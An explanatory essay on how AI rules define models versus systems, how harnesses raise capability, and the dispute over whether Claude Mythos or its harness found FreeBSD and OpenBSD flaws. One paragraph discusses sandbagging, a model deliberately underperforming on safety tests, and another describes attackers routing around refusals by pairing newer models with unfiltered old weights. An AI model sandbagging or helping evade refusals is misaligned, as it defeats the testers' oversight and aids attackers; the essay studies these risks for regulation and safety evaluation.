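AI agents usually fall under both the rules for general-purpose models and the rules for AI systems. The European Commission explains that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and is also a system, because it usually has an interface.

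Companies can have a lot at stake in where the line between model and system falls. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes the case of Clearview AI, which trained a facial recognition system on up to three billion images. When regulators argued that the system violated people's privacy, Clearview's defence depended on this distinction. It answered that its algorithm was a neutral model, separate from the database of faces. The company still operates in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia, mostly because privacy laws differ.

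The Act's strictest rules for models apply to those with "systemic risk", which it ties to capabilities that match or exceed those "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". This wording treats capability as a property of the model, as the weights view does. But testers can only record a capability by running the model in some harness, so the standard also depends on how well they tested the leading models.

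In practice, the main trigger is training computation, because the Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the Act's Code of Practice explain this rule and worry that it will soon cover too many models, perhaps hundreds within a few years. They had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be subject to the rules. The threshold can also miss systems that a harness has made more capable. Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁴ operations, then adds a new harness with a compute-equivalent gain of 9. The system now performs like a model trained with 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, but the legal figure is still 2 × 10²⁴. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, and the Act's criteria for doing so include the tools the model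 can use, but this requires a decision by officials.

The Act's rules for systems apply more directly to a new harness. They define a "substantial modification" as a change to a system already on the market that the original assessment did not foresee, and that affects the system's compliance with the rules for high-risk uses or changes its intended purpose. If a company sells software that ranks job applicants, a high-risk use, and then adds a tool that searches applicants' social media posts, the addition could be a substantial modification even though the weights are the same.

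### What the Code of Practice requires

The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models. Its safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, not to systems, but signatories accept that their risk assessments should include foreseeable system architecture, other software and computing power at run time.

The Code's glossary goes further by counting versions with different tools or safety measures as versions of the same model. In the notation used so far, the Code's "model" is therefore a collection of pairs (w,h), where w can also vary through fine-tuning. For risk assessment, the collection includes the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safety measures, and versions that many people use.

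The Code also specifies how hard testers should look for capabilities. Companies must use state-of-the-art elicitation, which can include changing the scaffolding, tools, prompts and computing time, or fine-tuning the model. At a minimum, testers must match the elicitation skills of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study, and the scaffolding and tools that ordinary users are likely to have. Together, these two requirements in effect define H, the class of allowed harnesses. A test of GPT-5.6 Sol that discarded its reasoning after every move would fail the second requirement, because OpenAI's own products keep that reasoning.

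Testers also need enough time and computing power, and access to the version with the fewest safety measures, since a filter can hide an ability. The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight companies' published tests with these requirements. It notes that Anthropic adapted computing time in its tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by using flexible token limits on cybersecurity tasks and by counting some tasks related to weapons of mass destruction as passed if any of five attempts succeeded.

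The Code can require a company to update its safety report on a model when old weights get a better harness. The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the model's risk no longer holds. The Code's examples include access to additional tools, more computation at run time, new integrations into systems, and major improvements in testing methods. If the company itself changes the model, it must finish the new assessment before selling the changed version. If the change comes from outside, the company has a "reasonable amount of time" after finding out to finish the assessment. Companies must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model's capabilities and tools haven't changed.

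One exemption in the Code could still let companies overlook the effect of a harness. A company can do less testing if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on light benchmarks. But changing the harness can reverse which of two models scores higher, as in the earlier example of models A and B multiplying six-digit numbers. A model that scores lower in a generic harness could therefore be more dangerous with tools. The Code requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty in this comparison but gives no number.

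### American laws based on training

California's SB 53 covers "frontier models", which it defines as foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. New York's RAISE Act also defines its scope by training computation. Writing a harness involves no training, so it can't bring a smaller model under either definition.

SB 53 is less clear about whether a new harness counts as a substantial modification of a model it already covers. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The largest developers must also explain in their safety frameworks how they decide which modifications are substantial. A company could include new harnesses in that policy, but SB 53's definition of a frontier model doesn't require it to. The European Code explicitly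 lists tools and run-time computation among the reasons for a new assessment.

### Published weights and hosted models

A company that runs a model on its own servers can add a filter, remove a tool or withdraw the model if someone finds a dangerous use for it. Once it publishes the weights, it cannot do any of this to copies that others have downloaded. Users of those copies can remove the filters and keep building better harnesses for years. A decision to publish should therefore depend on the best score anyone is likely to reach with the weights, which is closer to the potential curve than to the achieved curve on the day of release.

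The class H also has to be larger here than it was for dating progress, because an attacker could use harnesses written by later models. In two years, someone could ask a newer model to write a harness for weights published today, just as GPT-5.5 wrote one for GPT-5.4-mini.

The old weights add little danger if the attacker can use the newer model for the whole job. They add more if the newer model refuses harmful requests but helps with harmless-looking software, which the attacker can then combine with the unfiltered old weights.

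Hosting a model gives a company limited control over the harness, because customers who reach the model through a programming interface bring their own, as the developers of Strands Agents did with Claude Opus 5. The company still controls the filters and can watch for misuse, but only while its weights are secure. A thief can use stolen weights as freely as published ones. The Code of Practice describes one group of potential attackers as comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation.

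Lee Sharkey and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, offer useful terms for these cases in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*. A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do under any circumstances. Its contextual capabilities are what it can do with the tools, permissions and other resources it has now. Its reachable capabilities also include what it could do after using its present resources to get more.

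Suppose a travel assistant has a web browser but no way to run code. Its weights can write programs, so programming is one of its absolute capabilities. Running those programs is not one of its contextual capabilities, but it would be a reachable capability if the assistant could use its browser to open an account with a service that runs code.

A score in the travel harness measures contextual capability, and C(w) is a rough measure of absolute capability that depends on which harnesses H includes. Neither quite measures reachable capability, because the agent changes the harness during the task. Absolute capability matters most for published weights, since anyone who downloads them can supply any resources they like. For an agent on a company's servers, what it could reach starting from the permissions it already has is a more urgent concern.

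### When a test can limit risk

Safety testers want an upper bound on how much harm a model could do, but any score they measure is only a lower bound on C(w). A test can still give an upper bound on what a particular group of attackers could achieve if the testers search for good harnesses at least as well as those attackers would.

Suppose a company is worried about lone attackers and hires 100 skilled contractors to try to misuse its model. If the contractors have more time and expertise than the attackers and still fail, the attackers will probably fail too. Better harnesses will appear later, so the company has to repeat the test, but it can respond to what it finds while the model stays on its servers. If the weights are published, no team of contractors can stand in for everyone who might ever work on the model.

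The argument also fails if the model deliberately does badly on the test, which researchers call sandbagging. Experiments like those with password-locked models can only show whether testers recover a level of performance that someone has already seen, so they can't rule out a higher level that nobody has found.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework provides for testing models with scaffolding, so that the results also reflect systems that others are likely to build with them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 required full testing again once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated, even if the model had not otherwise become much more capable. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no better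 way to estimate how much those methods had added.

Developers can also leave a safety margin. If L is the score at which a model would be too dangerous without extra protection, and m is the most that harnesses are likely to add before the next test, the measured score should satisfy

s(w,h) + m < L.

If the limit L is 60% and the measured score is 40%, a margin m of 15 points would allow the release. But two memory settings added 25 points to GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, and a five-word prompt added 61 points to text-davinci-002's score on word problems. Even the smaller gain would take the model past the limit. Harness gains on well-studied programming tasks have often been much smaller, so m should be wider for dangerous tasks where people have done less work on harnesses.

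### Whether Mythos or its harness found the flaws

The dispute over whether capability belongs to a model's weights or to the whole system extended to a release decision in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, mainly because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. The company committed up to $100 million in usage credits to help them secure important programs with the model.

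In its launch documents for Mythos, Anthropic describes a "striking leap" in benchmark scores over its previous leading model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its security team used a simple harness, running Mythos in Claude Code with a prompt that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. The team started with the files that Claude had ranked as most likely to have one. The flaws it publicised included one in the operating system FreeBSD that had gone unnoticed for 17 years and one in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27.

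Stanislav Fort, founder of AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing such flaws, disagreed about where the capability lay. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he argued that "the moat is the system, not the model". He gave eight small, cheap models the relevant pieces of code and asked them to look for problems. All of them found the FreeBSD flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. Only one, GPT-OSS-120b, fully explained the OpenBSD flaw, although the prompt hinted at the cause.

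After publication, a reader pointed out that one of the small models also reported a flaw in the corrected version of the FreeBSD code. Fort then tested seven models on the corrected code, and only GPT-OSS-120b labelled it safe every time. This weakens the original result considerably, since a program that labels all code unsafe would also have flagged the original FreeBSD code.

False alarms matter even more when a model searches a whole program, because most files have no serious flaw. If 35 of 35,000 files contain one, a model that wrongly flags half of the rest produces more than 17,000 false alarms.

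Fort's second experiment, described in *System Over Model*, dealt with part of this problem by using a scanner that examines every file separately. The scanner calls a cheap model once to describe what the file does, again to look for flaws, and then further times to try to refute each finding. On the FreeBSD file, GPT-OSS-20b found the flaw in two of three runs. In all three runs on the corrected version, it did not report the flaw. In the earlier test, with a single prompt and no scanner, it had wrongly called the corrected code unsafe all three times. The two tests also differ in how much code the model saw, but the fall in false alarms looks like a real gain with the weights unchanged.

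The scanner then checked about 35,000 files of FreeBSD's core code and flagged hundreds of possible flaws. Fort examined the 30 to 40 most promising ones using coding assistants and human review, and FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed that some were real bugs. Model use for all the scanning and experiments cost less than $100, excluding the reviewers' time. The final selection also depended partly on the reviewers' skill. The scanner missed several flaws that AISLE had previously found with its full system.

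In *Needles and haystacks*, the security company Semgrep tested five models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, without a specialised harness. Each model received whole files and a short instruction to find the vulnerability. None gave a completely correct answer on the OpenBSD file in eight attempts each. They also failed to identify the FreeBSD flaw, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay by a security tester. Both companies tested GPT-5.4, which allows a rough comparison.

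| | Short prompt in Claude Code | AISLE's scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Found both flaws | – |
| GPT-5.4 | Found neither | Found the FreeBSD flaw in 3 of 3 runs |

The left column supports Anthropic, because much the same simple method worked with Mythos and failed with GPT-5.4. The bottom row supports AISLE, because a better harness let GPT-5.4 find a flaw it had missed. But AISLE knew about the FreeBSD flaw before it tested the scanner, and it reported no similar success with the OpenBSD one. The essay also notes that the company has a commercial interest in the result. The comparison lacks a score for Mythos in the scanner, which would show whether Mythos's advantage shrinks or grows in a specialised harness.

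Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw from exploiting it, which means using it to make a program do something it shouldn't. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, and found Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Some earlier comparisons found the two models nearly equal, partly because they used an early version of Mythos Preview with different weights, so a model's name doesn't always identify which weights were tested.

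Better harnesses had not closed the gap in exploitation. Anthropic reports that Mythos built full exploits for 21 of the 41 known flaws in a benchmark drawn from the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. No other model built any in the same set-up, and the only one to succeed in a different set-up built two, using a proprietary scaffold. Fort also concedes that building exploits may depend more on having a leading model, and his experiments tested only whether small models could reason about exploits, not whether they could build them.

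Epoch AI considers it unclear how much better Mythos is than earlier models at finding flaws. In May, 21 organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than the 2025 average, but spending on the search had also risen sharply. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Mythos found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, but according to the essay on Mythos, it accounted for 271 of the 423 security fixes made in Firefox in April. Epoch AI thinks Mythos's practical advantage in finding flaws may come mostly from fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws are serious.

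Later work has not removed the ambiguity. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes a researcher who replicated results of this kind using commercially available models in a specialised workflow, and who attributes the capability to the harness as well as the leading models. Fort has since cited AISLE's public credits for discovered flaws as evidence that the defensive ability was never confined to Mythos. Those credits show how good AISLE's whole system is, but the system has used many models, including Anthropic's, so the credits are little evidence of what small models can do.

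Whether restricting Mythos made sense depends on how much more attackers could do with it than with models they already had, using the best harness they could build for each. For simple flaws, the difference may have been small, in which case keeping Mythos from the public would have done little to stop attackers finding them. For exploits, the difference was large in April 2026, so Anthropic's case for the restriction rests mainly on those. A company that wants to secure its own software can instead compare whole systems by price, flaws found and false alarms, and a cheap model in a good scanner may be the better purchase even if Mythos has the stronger weights.
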